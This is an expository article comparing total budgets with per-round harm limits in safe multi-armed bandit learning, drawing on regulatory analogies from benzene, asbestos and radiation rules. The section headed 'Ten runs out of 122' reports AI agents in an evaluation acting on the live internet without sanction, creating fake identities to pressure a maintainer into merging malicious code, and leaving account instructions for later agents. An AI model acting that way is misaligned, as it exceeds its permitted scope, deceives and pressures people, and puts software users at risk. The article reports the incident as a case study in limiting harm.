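# Total budgets and per-round limits for safe bandit learning

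## A learner with costs, and the ways to limit them

A multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a learner picks one action from a fixed set, receives a reward, and uses what it has seen so far to pick better next time. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2017) traces the model to its first application, clinical trials meant to yield useful data while doing little harm to patients.

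In safe bandit learning, each action has a reward and a cost, which measures harm. Both are unknown at first, and the learner must keep the cost within a limit while estimating them. The limit can apply to the total cost over the whole run or to the cost in each round. These two kinds of limit need different algorithms, and a learner can stay within a total budget while exceeding a per-round limit thousands of times.

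### The basic model, and what costs add

There are K actions, known as arms, and T rounds. T is the horizon. In round $t$ the learner plays an arm $a_t$ and observes a reward between 0 and 1, a random draw from a distribution that belongs to that arm and does not change. It observes nothing about the arms it left alone. This restriction, bandit feedback, is what forces exploration, since a learner that always plays arm 1 never finds out whether arm 2 is better. Write $\mu(a)$ for the mean reward of arm $a$ and $\mu^*$ for the best of these means. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward of a stated benchmark minus the reward the learner earned:

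$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Each play now also produces a cost $c_t$ between 0 and 1, with mean $c(a)$, and the learner sees the cost only of the arm it plays. Without earlier data or a known relation between the arms, it can learn how often an arm does harm only by playing it and letting the harm happen. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) points out that exploration then uses up budget as well as time. A costly trial leaves less of the budget for later rounds, and because costs are random, the learner cannot know beforehand how much less. The benchmark policy used to define regret must also satisfy the limit, because otherwise the learner is compared with a policy it would not be allowed to use.

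### A running example

In this example, a learner plays T = 10,000 rounds and chooses one of three arms in each. The cost of a round is 1 if a harm occurs and 0 if not, so an arm's mean cost is its probability of harm. The null arm skips the round, earns nothing and harms nobody. The cautious arm has mean reward 0.4 and harm probability 0.05, and the bold arm has mean reward 0.8 and harm probability 0.25. The total budget B is 1,000 harms, which gives a budget rate B/T of 0.10 per round. The learner knows the null arm's reward and harm probability but not those of the other two arms.

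With no limit, the best plan is the bold arm throughout, for an expected reward of 8,000 and 2,500 harms. The cautious arm throughout earns 4,000 with about 500 harms, so half the budget goes unused. A mixed policy, meaning a probability distribution from which the learner draws each round's arm, can land in between. Three parts cautious to one part bold costs exactly 0.10 per round on average and earns 0.5. (Finding the best mix is a small linear program, a matter for later.)

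### Six ways to write the limit

Let $\pi_t(a)$ be the probability that the learner's policy plays arm $a$ in round $t$, and let $\tau$ be a per-round threshold, set here to 0.10 to match the budget rate.

| Form of limit | In symbols | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget with a hard stop | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \le B$ | At most 1,000 harms, in any order |
| Total that may run over a little | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \le B + o(T)$ | 1,000 harms plus an excess that grows slower than T |
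| Prefix budget | $\sum_{s=1}^{t} c_s \le tB/T$ for every $t$ | At most 1 harm by round 10, at most 100 by round 1,000 |
| Per-round limit on the policy's expected cost | $\sum_a \pi_t(a)\,c(a) \le \tau$ for every $t$ | The three-to-one mix is allowed |
| Per-round limit on the arm's expected cost | $c(a_t) \le \tau$ for every $t$ | Null and cautious arms only |
| Per-round limit on the cost that occurs | $c_t \le \tau$ for every $t$, or $\Pr(c_t \le \tau) \ge 1-\delta$ | No harm at all, or harm with probability at most $\delta$ |

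*Bandits with Knapsacks* uses a hard stop. Play ends at the first round in which the total cost exceeds the budget, which is equivalent to playing the null arm until round T. Each round costs at most 1, so the overshoot is at most 1. Badanidiyuru and colleagues note that the learner can avoid even this overshoot by excluding any arm that could break the budget in the current round, without significantly worsening their regret bounds.

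A stop guarantees that the budget is not exceeded, whatever the learner does. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) contrasts this with limits that hold only in expectation, where the learner can trade some violation for reward. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) identifies Mahdavi and colleagues (2012) as an early treatment of that trade-off. They replaced constraints on each round with constraints on the aggregate. The $o(T)$ in the table means that the average excess per round shrinks towards zero as runs get longer, but bounding the excess in a single run of 10,000 rounds also requires the constants.

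Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks*, study the prefix budget, under which the learner's total harm at every round must stay within the allowance accumulated by then. In the example, nine rounds of allowance add up to 0.9 of a harm, so a learner that must never break the limit has to play the null arm for the first nine rounds.

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) places a per-round limit on the policy. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) covers limits on both the policy and the arm. It describes the arm-level limit, which must hold with high probability, as often too conservative. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) limits the cost that actually occurs. Its guarantee applies to each round separately, with a tolerated failure probability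 $\delta$. Over 10,000 rounds, $\delta$ = 0.05 still permits 500 breaches on average. A guarantee that covers all rounds together with probability 0.95 is far stronger, because it allows a breach in only 1 run out of 20. Published results use both kinds of guarantee, with nearly the same notation.

### Which forms imply which

If form X implies form Y, a learner that satisfies X also satisfies Y, so the best reward under X can be no higher than the best reward under Y.

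A prefix budget implies the total budget, because it also applies at the last round. A total budget with a hard stop also satisfies the version that allows overruns. If every arm that a policy can draw has expected cost at most 0.10, so does the policy. The converse is false, since the three-to-one mix averages 0.10 but plays the bold arm, which has expected cost 0.25, in a quarter of its rounds. The strictest limit, $c_t \le \tau$ in every round, implies all the others.

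Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, rank a cumulative limit that holds in every round as stricter than a limit on the total over the horizon but weaker than a per-round limit on the arm. This ordering is correct for their definitions because all of those limits concern expected costs, and expected costs of at most $\tau$ per round add up to at most $\tau t$ after $t$ rounds. It does not carry over to harms that actually occur. If the learner plays the cautious arm from the first round, it stays well within the per-round limit on the arm, yet the chance of at least one harm in the first nine rounds is $1 - 0.95^9$, about 37%, and any such harm breaks the prefix budget.

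A learner can exceed the total budget in the same way. If it plays the three-to-one mix throughout, it meets the policy-level limit in every round and causes 1,000 harms on average, with a standard deviation of 30, so nearly half of all runs finish over budget. With high probability, a per-round limit on expected cost does keep the overrun to an amount that grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

Meeting a total budget does not guarantee meeting a per-round limit. A learner can play the bold arm from the start, use up the 1,000 harms around round 4,000, and skip the remaining 6,000 rounds. It stays within its total budget and earns about 3,200, but it exceeds both expected-cost limits in every round it plays. Even a prefix budget allows long runs of such rounds. After 5,000 null rounds, the learner has an unused allowance of 500 harms. The bold arm reduces this by 0.15 per round on average, so the learner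 can play it for about 3,300 rounds in a row.

A limit on expected cost and a limit that the cost must meet with probability $1-\delta$ do not imply each other either. An arm that costs 0.10 in 95% of rounds and 1 in the other 5% satisfies $\Pr(c_t \le 0.10) \ge 0.95$, but its mean cost is 0.145, which is above 0.10. An arm that costs 1 with probability 0.09 and 0 otherwise has a mean of only 0.09, but it exceeds the threshold in 9% of rounds, more than the 5% allowed. The distinction mostly disappears in the running example because harms are all-or-nothing. For a given arm, keeping the realised cost at or below 0.10 with probability at least 0.90 is the same condition as keeping the expected cost at or below 0.10.

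### Confidence bounds, optimism and slack

A learner never has $c(a)$ itself, only an average over the rounds in which it played the arm. A confidence bound states how far off that average can be. In Slivkins's version, after $n$ plays the true mean lies within a radius of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}$$

of the observed average, and this holds for all arms and all rounds at once with probability at least $1 - 2/T^2$. Adding the radius gives an upper confidence bound, subtracting it a lower one. The formula also shows what knowledge about cost costs. To establish that the bold arm's harm rate exceeds 0.10, the radius has to shrink to about 0.15. That takes some 820 plays and about 205 harms, a fifth of the budget. To establish that the cautious arm is below 0.10 takes a radius of 0.05 and roughly 7,400 plays, nearly three-quarters of the run. Intervals that exploit the low variance of rare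 events bring these numbers down a good deal, though not to zero.

The learner has to pick a number between the two bounds to act on. For rewards, the standard choice is optimism, which means acting as if each arm were as good as the data allow. An arm then looks attractive if it has given high rewards or has hardly been tried. For costs, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, who work under a total budget, are also optimistic and use the lower bound, while Pacchiano and colleagues, who work under a per-round limit on the policy, are pessimistic and use the upper bound. Suppose the cautious arm has produced 5 harms in 100 plays. The radius is 0.43, so the data are consistent with any harm rate from 0 to 0.48. An optimistic learner treats the arm as harmless. A pessimistic one treats its harm rate as nearly five times the limit, and mixes it in for at most about one round in five, with the null arm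 in the rest. A mistaken trial uses up some of a total budget and corrects the estimate, but it may itself violate a per-round limit.

Slack is the margin by which some available policy stays strictly below the limit. In optimisation theory, the existence of such a policy is Slater's condition. In the example, the null arm gives slack of 0.10 and the cautious arm 0.05. Liu and colleagues require only that some policy with slack exists, possibly a mixed one. Pacchiano and colleagues require a specific arm that the learner knows to be safe, because their limit binds from the first round, before there are any data. Slack makes early exploration possible. With the null arm to fall back on, a learner under the policy-level limit can immediately give a completely unknown arm a probability of 0.10, because even if that arm always did harm, the policy's expected cost would be 0.10. Under the arm-level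 limit, it cannot play the unknown arm at all unless something else bounds the arm's cost. Learning is slower when there is less slack. The regret bound in the 2024 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues grows with the ratio $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$, where $r_0$ and $c_0$ are the safe arm's reward and cost. That ratio is 10 for the null arm and 12 for the cautious arm, so by this measure the cautious arm's reward does not quite make up for its smaller slack.

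### Where the forms came from

Total budgets came from commerce. The main examples in *Bandits with Knapsacks* are a retailer with B items to sell to T customers, a buyer with a fixed sum to spend, and an advertiser whose budget covers several ads. Each item sold early leaves one fewer for later, whichever customer buys it. The prefix budget fits a supply that arrives over time. Elumar and colleagues give the examples of a factory that produces at a constant rate and cannot ship goods it has not made yet, and a satellite that runs on a battery recharged by solar panels.

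The motivating examples for per-round limits are different. Pacchiano and colleagues give the example of a drug that relieves a symptom but should not have too many side effects. Dragazis and Pacchiano add robots and vehicles, where the action changes the spread of outcomes as well as their average. A faster motion makes a robot's next position less predictable, so a single round can be disastrous even when the mean cost is acceptable. Their algorithm also shows how structure can replace a safe arm known beforehand. In their model, a dose of zero is always safe, and the learner can use a known dose-response curve and known bounds on the cost to work out how large a first dose it can risk.

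Readers cannot tell from the word "safe" alone which of these limits a method keeps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in reinforcement learning, the wider field in which actions also change the situation the learner faces next. They attribute it to the variety of constraint formulations and to how little researchers have explored the relations among them. Anyone choosing a limit therefore needs to decide, before comparing algorithms or regret bounds, whether a harm avoided in round 4,000 makes up for a harm that occurred in round 40.

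## Deciding whether the harm can be added up across rounds

A total budget lets harmless rounds offset harmful ones. This is reasonable when the damage is proportional to the sum of the costs, every event is recoverable, timing does not matter, the people harmed would accept pooling harm across rounds, and the run has a known end. If one of these conditions fails, a learner can stay within its budget and still do much more damage than the person who set it intended.

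### Damage proportional to the sum

Suppose costs are on a raw scale, before they are rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the damage done in a round is the square of its cost. Ten rounds of cost 1 do 10 units of damage, while one round of cost 10 does 100. The total cost is 10 in both cases, so a budget of 10 allows either. Damage that grows faster than cost in this way is convex. Threshold damage is the extreme case. If costs below 5 do nothing and a cost of 5 or more wrecks the equipment, the ten small rounds are harmless but the one large round destroys the equipment.

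A bandit algorithm that tracks only mean cost cannot distinguish between two arms with the same mean, even if one does much more damage. Suppose one arm has a cost of 1 in every round, and another has a cost of 10 in one round out of ten and 0 in the rest. Both have a mean cost of 1, but if damage is the square of cost, the second does ten times as much damage. When damage depends only on the cost of the current round and the operator knows the formula, an easy fix is to have the learner track damage instead of cost. This works less well when large costs are rare. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per round has a 37% chance of never happening in 10,000 rounds, in which case the learner has no data from which to estimate its damage.

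American regulators faced this problem with benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia. *Benzene* (1987), from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), summarises a rule that cut the permitted 8-hour average from 10 parts per million to 1 and added a short-term limit of 5 over any 15 minutes. Millar, who directed the federal research institute for workplace health, had argued in *NIOSH Testimony on the Occupational Safety and Health Administration Proposed Rule* (1986) that limiting the average was not enough. A worker could breathe benzene at 32 parts per million for 15 minutes and clean air for the rest of an 8-hour shift, and the average would still be 1. OSHA had also asked about averaging over a 40-hour week, and Millar replied that this would allow more than 150 parts per million for 15 minutes. Under the adopted rule, a worker exposed at the short-term limit would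 use up the day's allowance in 96 minutes.

The evidence that peaks did extra harm was weaker than the evidence on totals. Millar cited a study of chemical workers exposed to intermittent peaks below 25 parts per million. Their risk of dying from lymphatic and blood cancers was about 3.4 times normal, but the study lacked detailed records of past exposure. For a group of rubber workers, cumulative dose fitted the deaths better than any other measure the researchers tried.

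OSHA adopted a short-term limit for asbestos without evidence that a burst of exposure does more harm than the same dose spread over the day. *Occupational Exposure to Asbestos, Tremolite, Anthophyllite, and Actinolite* (1988) explains the decision. In 1986, OSHA set an 8-hour average limit of 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre and declined to limit bursts because it lacked such evidence. A federal appeals court, ruling on a different chemical, then held that this reason was insufficient and that OSHA had to adopt a short-term limit if it was feasible and would further reduce a significant risk. OSHA added a limit of 1 fibre per cubic centimetre averaged over 30 minutes. For a worker exposed only during one half-hour burst, the 8-hour limit alone would have allowed 3.2 fibres per cubic centimetre during the burst. The short-term limit keeps that worker's 8-hour average to at most 0.063 fibres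 per cubic centimetre. Assuming that cancer risk rises linearly with cumulative dose, OSHA estimated that the short-term limit would save about 118 lives among some 35,800 workers.

A per-round limit can be worth having even when harm adds up exactly across rounds, because it lowers the total. OSHA wanted a limit on short bursts of exposure because people doing short jobs such as brake repairs could meet the average limit with poor methods, and the extra limit would push their employers towards better ones. A bandit learner's operator who only wants a lower total can get it more directly by lowering the budget B.

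In differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for published statistics, the sum is the right quantity by construction. A publishing method has privacy loss $\varepsilon$ if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Two releases with independent randomness change it by at most

$$e^{\varepsilon_1} \cdot e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2},$$

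so the losses add, and the data holder can set a total privacy budget. Ten queries at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ carry the same bound as one query at $\varepsilon = 1$. The factor itself grows exponentially with the total, so ten times the budget is far more than ten times as bad. But for a fixed total it makes no difference how the queries divide it up. For one person, then, strict proportionality is more than a budget needs, and it is enough that the damage depends only on the sum. Proportionality becomes important once the sum runs over several people.

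### Recovery from single events

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, use an error budget. A service that promises 99.9% availability over 30 days may be down for about 43 minutes in that time. The team can use those minutes for risky releases, and it slows its releases when the minutes run out. The scheme works because most outages end and leave the service as it was. But a one-minute outage that deletes customers' data would use the same share of the budget as a one-minute outage that deletes nothing.

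In the running example, suppose one harm in 500 is permanent and the rest heal. A learner that uses its full budget of 1,000 harms causes two permanent ones on average, and the chance of at least one is 86%. To keep that chance below 5%, the budget could be at most 25 harms. The operator could not tell permanent harms from temporary ones in the recorded costs, because every harm counts as 1.

Some irreversible harms can still have a budget. No one can take back a published statistic or a dose of radiation, but both have budgets because each addition is normally small compared with the total allowed. A budget doesn't work when a single event can do more damage than the whole budget was meant to permit.

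### Timing

Suppose a repair crew can deal with two harms in every ten rounds, and any beyond that do lasting damage. If the learner spreads its 1,000 harms over all 10,000 rounds by playing the three-to-one mix of cautious and bold arms, the chance of three or more harms in a block of ten is 7%, which gives about 70 overloaded blocks. If it plays the bold arm until the budget runs out, around round 4,000, the chance per block is 47%, which gives about 190 overloaded blocks for the same total number of harms.

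Benzene clears from the body gradually, so the amount present depends on when the doses arrive as well as on their total. Millar described an experiment in which human volunteers cleared part of the benzene quickly, with a half-time of about 2.5 hours, and the rest slowly, with a half-time of about 24 hours. If a worker takes in one unit of the slow part each day, the body holds 1.94 units just after the fifth dose ($1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{16}$). If the same five doses arrive a week apart, it never holds much more than 1. A weekly total doesn't show whether the exposure was spread over the week or concentrated on one day, and a total over several months doesn't even show whether it was concentrated in one week.

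A shorter accounting period reduces the problem because fewer harms can bunch together within it, but it also leaves fewer rounds in which to offset them. When the period is a single round, the budget is a per-round limit.

### Pooling between people

The rubber workers show why a total that is sound for one person can fail when it combines two people's exposure. Millar reported that 40 years at 5 parts per million multiplies the odds of dying from leukaemia by 14.8, and 40 years at 10 multiplies them by 221. (The second figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 4.8 to 9,897.) Two workers at 5 have the same combined exposure as one worker at 10 and one in clean air, but in the second case the combined risk is much larger and falls almost entirely on one worker. The benzene rule therefore allows no pooling between workers. In eCFR's *Benzene*, the regulation as of July 2026,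 both the 8-hour and the 15-minute limits apply to each employee. Cleaner air later in a shift can offset a worker's earlier high exposure, but a colleague's cleaner air cannot.

Radiation rules also limit both the total dose over several years and the dose in any single year. The International Atomic Energy Agency limits workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no single year above 50. For skin, the limit applies to the most heavily irradiated square centimetre, so a dose that burns one hand is not averaged over the whole body. Members of the public, who did not choose to work with radiation, have a limit of 1 millisievert a year.

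Asking people helps establish whether they would accept pooling. In Britain, an employer who wants to use the five-year limit has to justify it. Ionactive's *IRR17 (12)*, a guidance page on the British radiation regulations, lists other requirements, including consulting the affected employees, informing them and recording the reasons. Consultation is weaker than consent, since the employer may go ahead over an objection, but most bandit learners run without even consulting the people whose clicks, prescriptions or loan applications make up the rounds. If each round concerns a different person, a total can also hide harm that the learner has shifted from one group to another.

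Adding up harm across rounds is easiest to defend when one party bears all of it and also sets the budget. A firm that loses its own money on failed advertisements can decide that a small loss in March makes up for a large one in February.

### A known end

A budget of 1,000 harms is meaningful only for a stated number of rounds, here 10,000. If the learner plays the bold arm from the start and the operator cancels the run at round 4,000, about 1,000 harms will have occurred, when a proportionate share would be 400. A prefix budget prevents this, but it does not help with a run that never ends. If the operator starts a new run with a new budget whenever the old one is used up, the total harm has no limit.

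An accounting period's start date can matter as much as its length. The IAEA starts the five-year period on a fixed date and does not allow averaging over earlier years. If the periods follow one another as fixed blocks, a worker could receive 50 millisieverts in each of the last two years of one block and the first two years of the next, for a total of 200 in four years, without exceeding the limit of 100 in either block. *Dose limits*, a schedule in UK legislation, prevents this by applying the limit of 100 to any five consecutive calendar years.

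Switching between rules creates a similar gap. A worker could receive 50 millisieverts in one year under the five-year limit, then 20 in each of the next four under an annual limit, for a total of 130. Ionactive's list of employer duties includes restrictions on going back to the annual limit. The same problem occurs when T or B is changed partway through a bandit experiment. The operator can prevent this by fixing both in advance and carrying any excess over the budget into the next run.

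### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven AI models on a cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. If each run is a round, and a round with any such action counts as one harm, the rate is 0.082. That is below the budget rate of 0.10 in the running example, which would have allowed two more harms.

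In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. If the code had been merged, the 112 runs without incident would not have reduced the harm to anyone who installed it. AISI did not average the case with those runs either. It declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

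The case fails other tests too. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so an event in one run made further events more likely. The pooled rate also covers very different models. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, so its rate was 21%, about twice the limit. Finally, the actions began on July 25, three days before a general network alarm revealed them, so a hard stop could not have responded to them during that time.

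AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The test conditions were unusual, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no solution within its scope. The 8% is therefore a poor guide to how often agents behave like this in ordinary use, though the objection to offsetting would be the same if the rate were 1%.

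### The case for a budget

Almost any useful activity causes some harm, and the regulators who set the limits above accepted a good deal of it. OSHA estimated a lifetime risk of 6.7 cancer deaths per 1,000 workers exposed at its average limit for asbestos, and it expected 5 to 16 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers exposed to benzene at 1 part per million. A rule allowing no harm would have closed the workplaces. In the running example, that rule allows only the null arm and gives up the 5,000 that the three-to-one mix would earn.

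Strict limits also slow learning. Hou, Tan and Zhong (2023), in *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, study a learner that picks a set of items in each round, such as advertisements to post. The learner must, with high probability, keep the combined risk of every set below a threshold throughout the run. When the algorithm cannot yet show that a promising set is safe, it splits the set and tries the parts in separate rounds. A set split in three takes two extra rounds, and the learner loses the full reward of the best safe set for each extra round.

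A total budget is also easier to check than a per-round limit. Anyone with the record can add up the harms and compare the sum with the budget of 1,000. But they can only infer whether a learner kept the expected harm of a single round within a limit, because that expectation is never observed.

The argument about unavoidable harm is right, but it supports a limit above zero rather than offsetting harm across rounds. In the running example, the three-to-one mix also satisfies the per-round limit on the policy's expected cost, so that limit loses no reward once the learner knows the costs. It does lose reward during the learning phase, and in settings where some rounds offer much more reward per unit of cost than others. The measurement argument is stronger, provided that each harm is about as bad as the next. When severity varies, an exact count of harms doesn't measure how much harm was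 done.

### The case for per-event limits

Later good behaviour does not undo damage that is irreversible or begins at a threshold, and sparing one person does not compensate another who was harmed. Dragazis and Pacchiano accept that controlling cumulative cost is enough for some applications, but argue that many safety-critical ones need cost to be controlled at every step. Their argument is hard to dispute when a single event can be catastrophic.

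Per-round limits on the probability of a catastrophe also have to be added up across rounds. If the probability is 1 in 10,000 per round, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 rounds is 63%. To keep that chance at 5%, the operator has to bring the average down to about 5 in a million per round, which amounts to setting a total budget of 0.05 for the probability of catastrophe. A guarantee that covers all rounds together, like the one in Hou and colleagues, is therefore the right kind when a single event counts as failure.

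A learner cannot establish a rate of 5 in a million from 10,000 rounds of its own data, so protection against such rare events has to come from elsewhere, usually from removing the dangerous action from the learner's choices. AISI took this approach, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring that can block actions outside the test's scope.

The argument about victims also has a weakness, because a limit on each event controls each person's risk but doesn't cap how many people are harmed. The cautious arm stays within a limit of 0.10 in every round, but over 100,000 rounds it harms about 5,000 people. Someone who cares about both individual risk and the total number harmed will want both kinds of limit, which the benzene and radiation rules set for each worker.

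The table matches types of harm to the forms of limit from the first section. If a harm fits more than one row, the lower row should apply.

| Type of harm | Form of limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small, recoverable and proportional to the sum, in a run with a known end | Total budget with a hard stop | Minutes of downtime in a month |
| The same, but the run may end early | Prefix budget | A trial that a sponsor can cancel |
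| Convex in the cost of the round, with a known formula | Total budget charged in damage instead of cost | Damage equal to cost squared |
| Worse when events fall close together | Per-round limit on the policy's expected cost, or a budget over a short period | Harms that overload a repair crew |
| Builds up in one person | A separate budget for each person, with a cap on short periods | Benzene, radiation |
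| Falls on a different person each round, without agreement to pooling | Per-round limit on the arm's expected cost | Side effects of a drug |
| Irreversible, or severe above a threshold | Per-round limit on the cost that occurs, with one failure probability for the whole run | An agent's attack on outside software |

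## Computing the best reward a total budget allows

An operator can find the most reward a total budget allows by solving a small linear program, which maximises one weighted sum subject to limits on others. In the running example, the three-to-one mix of cautious and bold earns 5,000, and no policy within the budget can earn more on average. This maximum is the usual benchmark for regret under a total budget.

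### The linear program

Choose a probability $\pi(a)$ for each arm so as to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_a \pi(a)\,\mu(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{B}{T}, \quad \sum_a \pi(a) = 1, \quad \pi(a) \ge 0.$$

Call the largest attainable value $V$. It is a reward per round, so the benchmark for the whole run is $TV$.

The running example can be solved by hand. Playing the cautious arm in every round gives a reward of 4,000 and uses 500 of the 1,000 allowed harms. Replacing a cautious round with a bold one adds 0.4 to the expected reward and 0.20 to the expected harms. The 500 spare harms therefore allow 2,500 replacements, which add 1,000 to the reward. So the best mix plays the bold arm in 25% of rounds and the cautious arm in the rest, for a reward of 0.5 per round and 5,000 in total, compared with 4,000 for the cautious arm, which is the best fixed arm.

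Each extra harm in the budget buys $0.4/0.20 = 2$ units of reward. This exchange rate is the price of a harm, and it depends on the size of the budget:

| Total budget B | Best mix | Best reward | Price per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Cautious and null | 8B | 8 |
| 500 to 2,500 | Cautious and bold | 3,000 + 2B | 2 |
| Above 2,500 | Bold only | 8,000 | 0 |

The table helps an operator choose a budget as well as stay within it. An operator who would give up 3 units of reward to avoid one harm should choose a budget of 500, because each harm beyond that adds only 2 units.

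### Why no policy can earn more

The bound covers not only fixed mixes but also policies that react to every past outcome and can save budget early to spend it late. The argument has three steps. Let $N(a)$ be the expected number of rounds in which the policy plays arm $a$, counting any rounds after a hard stop as plays of the null arm.

1. The policy picks each arm before it sees that round's reward and cost. Its expected total reward is therefore $\sum_a N(a)\mu(a)$, and its expected total cost is $\sum_a N(a)c(a)$.
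2. The total cost never exceeds B, so the expected total cost is at most B.
3. The numbers $N(a)$ add up to T. Dividing them by T gives probabilities that satisfy every constraint of the linear program, so the expected reward is at most $TV$.

If the hard stop lets the last round overshoot the budget by one harm, the bound rises from 5,000 to at most 5,002, because one more harm allows at most 2 more units of reward.

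Badanidiyuru and colleagues mention this argument but prove the bound through prices, and their route also shows where a policy loses reward. In the running example, put a price of 2 on each harm and 0.3 on each round. A cautious round then uses resources worth $2 \times 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.4$ and earns 0.4. A bold round uses $2 \times 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.8$ and earns 0.8. A null round uses 0.3 and earns nothing. The whole endowment is worth $2 \times 1{,}000 + 0.3 \times 10{,}000 = 5{,}000$, and no arm earns more than it uses up. Hence, for any policy that stays within the budget,

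$$5{,}000 - \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\text{unused harms}] + 0.3\,\mathbb{E}[\text{null rounds}].$$

Playing bold until the budget runs out leaves about 6,000 null rounds and loses 1,800. Playing cautious throughout leaves 500 harms unused and loses 1,000. In *The Symmetry between Arms and Knapsacks*, Li, Sun and Ye (2021) derive a general version for any number of arms and budgets, in which regret comes from playing inferior arms and from leaving resources unused. They point out that the second source is easy to overlook.

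Even a learner that knows every harm rate loses reward when it leaves budget unused or runs out early. Suppose it plays the three-to-one mix in every round, with a hard stop. The standard deviation is 30 harms, so some runs end with unused budget and others stop early. On average, this leaves about 12 unused harms and 120 null rounds, a loss of about 60. The learner does better if it plays bold whenever the remaining budget per remaining round is above 0.10 and cautious whenever it is below. It then ends the run within about one harm of the budget and loses only a few units.

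The three benchmarks are therefore close. The linear program gives 5,000, the best adaptive policy earns slightly less, and the best fixed mix earns about 4,940. Most researchers use the linear program because it is easy to compute. With several budgets, the best adaptive policy depends on how much of each is left, and Badanidiyuru and colleagues doubt that any algorithm can compute it efficiently (in polynomial time).

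### How much a mixture can gain over a fixed arm

A learner that searches only for the best single arm would earn 4,000 in the running example, four-fifths of what is available. With more budgets, the loss can be much larger. Badanidiyuru and colleagues give an example with d resources and d arms. Each resource has a budget of B, and each arm always earns 1 and uses one unit of only its own resource. A learner that sticks to one arm earns B before it has to stop, while one that takes the arms in turn earns dB if the run is long enough. Choosing an arm uniformly at random in each round does about as well, so the gain comes from mixing the arms and doesn't depend on their order.

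The same thing would happen in a trial of ten equally effective drugs, each with a different side effect that has its own cap. Prescribing only one drug until its side effect reaches the cap would treat a tenth of the patients that the caps together allow.

With one cost budget and a time limit, mixing arms can earn at most twice as much as playing the best single arm and skipping rounds when needed. The best mix needs at most two arms, because a linear program of this kind has a solution that uses no more arms than it has binding limits. A learner can play only the arm that contributes more to the reward, for as many rounds as the mix would, and skip the rest. This stays within the budget in expectation and earns at least half the mix's reward.

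### The same benchmark under a per-round limit

Suppose that, instead of a total budget, the policy's expected cost in every round can be at most $\tau = B/T$. The learner then does best by maximising expected reward in each round over the distributions that meet this limit. This is the same linear program, solved once per round, so the best total expected reward is again $TV$. In *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, Agrawal and Devanur (2014) also write the program for a total budget as a choice of distribution with expected cost at most $B/T$.

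If the operator knows the harm rates, the policy-level limit therefore does not reduce the benchmark reward in general, not only in the running example. The stricter per-round limits do reduce it. In that example, the best total falls to 4,000 under a limit of 0.10 on the arm's expected cost, and to 0 if no harm is acceptable. The result for the policy-level limit also assumes that rewards and costs stay the same throughout, an assumption that a later section drops.

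The two constraints differ in how they let a learner spread its spending over the rounds. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, describe a case with a budget of T/2 and a single useful arm that always earns 1 and always costs 1. A learner that alternates between this arm and the null arm earns T/2, which equals the benchmark, so it has zero regret. But its expected cost is 1 in every second round, twice the average budget of one half per round. To earn the same expected total under the per-round limit, it would have to toss a fair coin in every round to choose between the two arms.

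Unused harm allowance also carries over to later rounds under a total budget, but not under a per-round limit. Suppose the learner in the running example plays only the cautious arm for the first 2,000 rounds, then earns as much reward as its limit allows. After those 2,000 rounds, it has earned 800 and used about 100 harms. Under a total budget, it has 900 harms left for the remaining 8,000 rounds, enough to raise the bold arm's share to 31%, and it still finishes with 5,000. Under the per-round limit, the share cannot exceed 25%, so the learner earns 4,000 in the remaining rounds and finishes with 4,800, losing 200 to the slow start. This is a substantial advantage of the total budget for a learner that does not yet know the harm rates.

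### What learning costs in the worst case

The learner has to find the right mix while it is spending the budget. Write OPT for the expected reward of the best adaptive policy and B for the smallest budget. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that, with K arms, regret need not exceed the order of

$$\sqrt{K\,\mathrm{OPT}} + \mathrm{OPT}\sqrt{\frac{K}{B}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the ordinary price of learning which arms pay well, and it would be there with no limit on cost.

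The second term comes from learning the costs. Their confidence radius for an arm with harm rate $c$ after $n$ plays is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,c}{n}} + \frac{C}{n},$$

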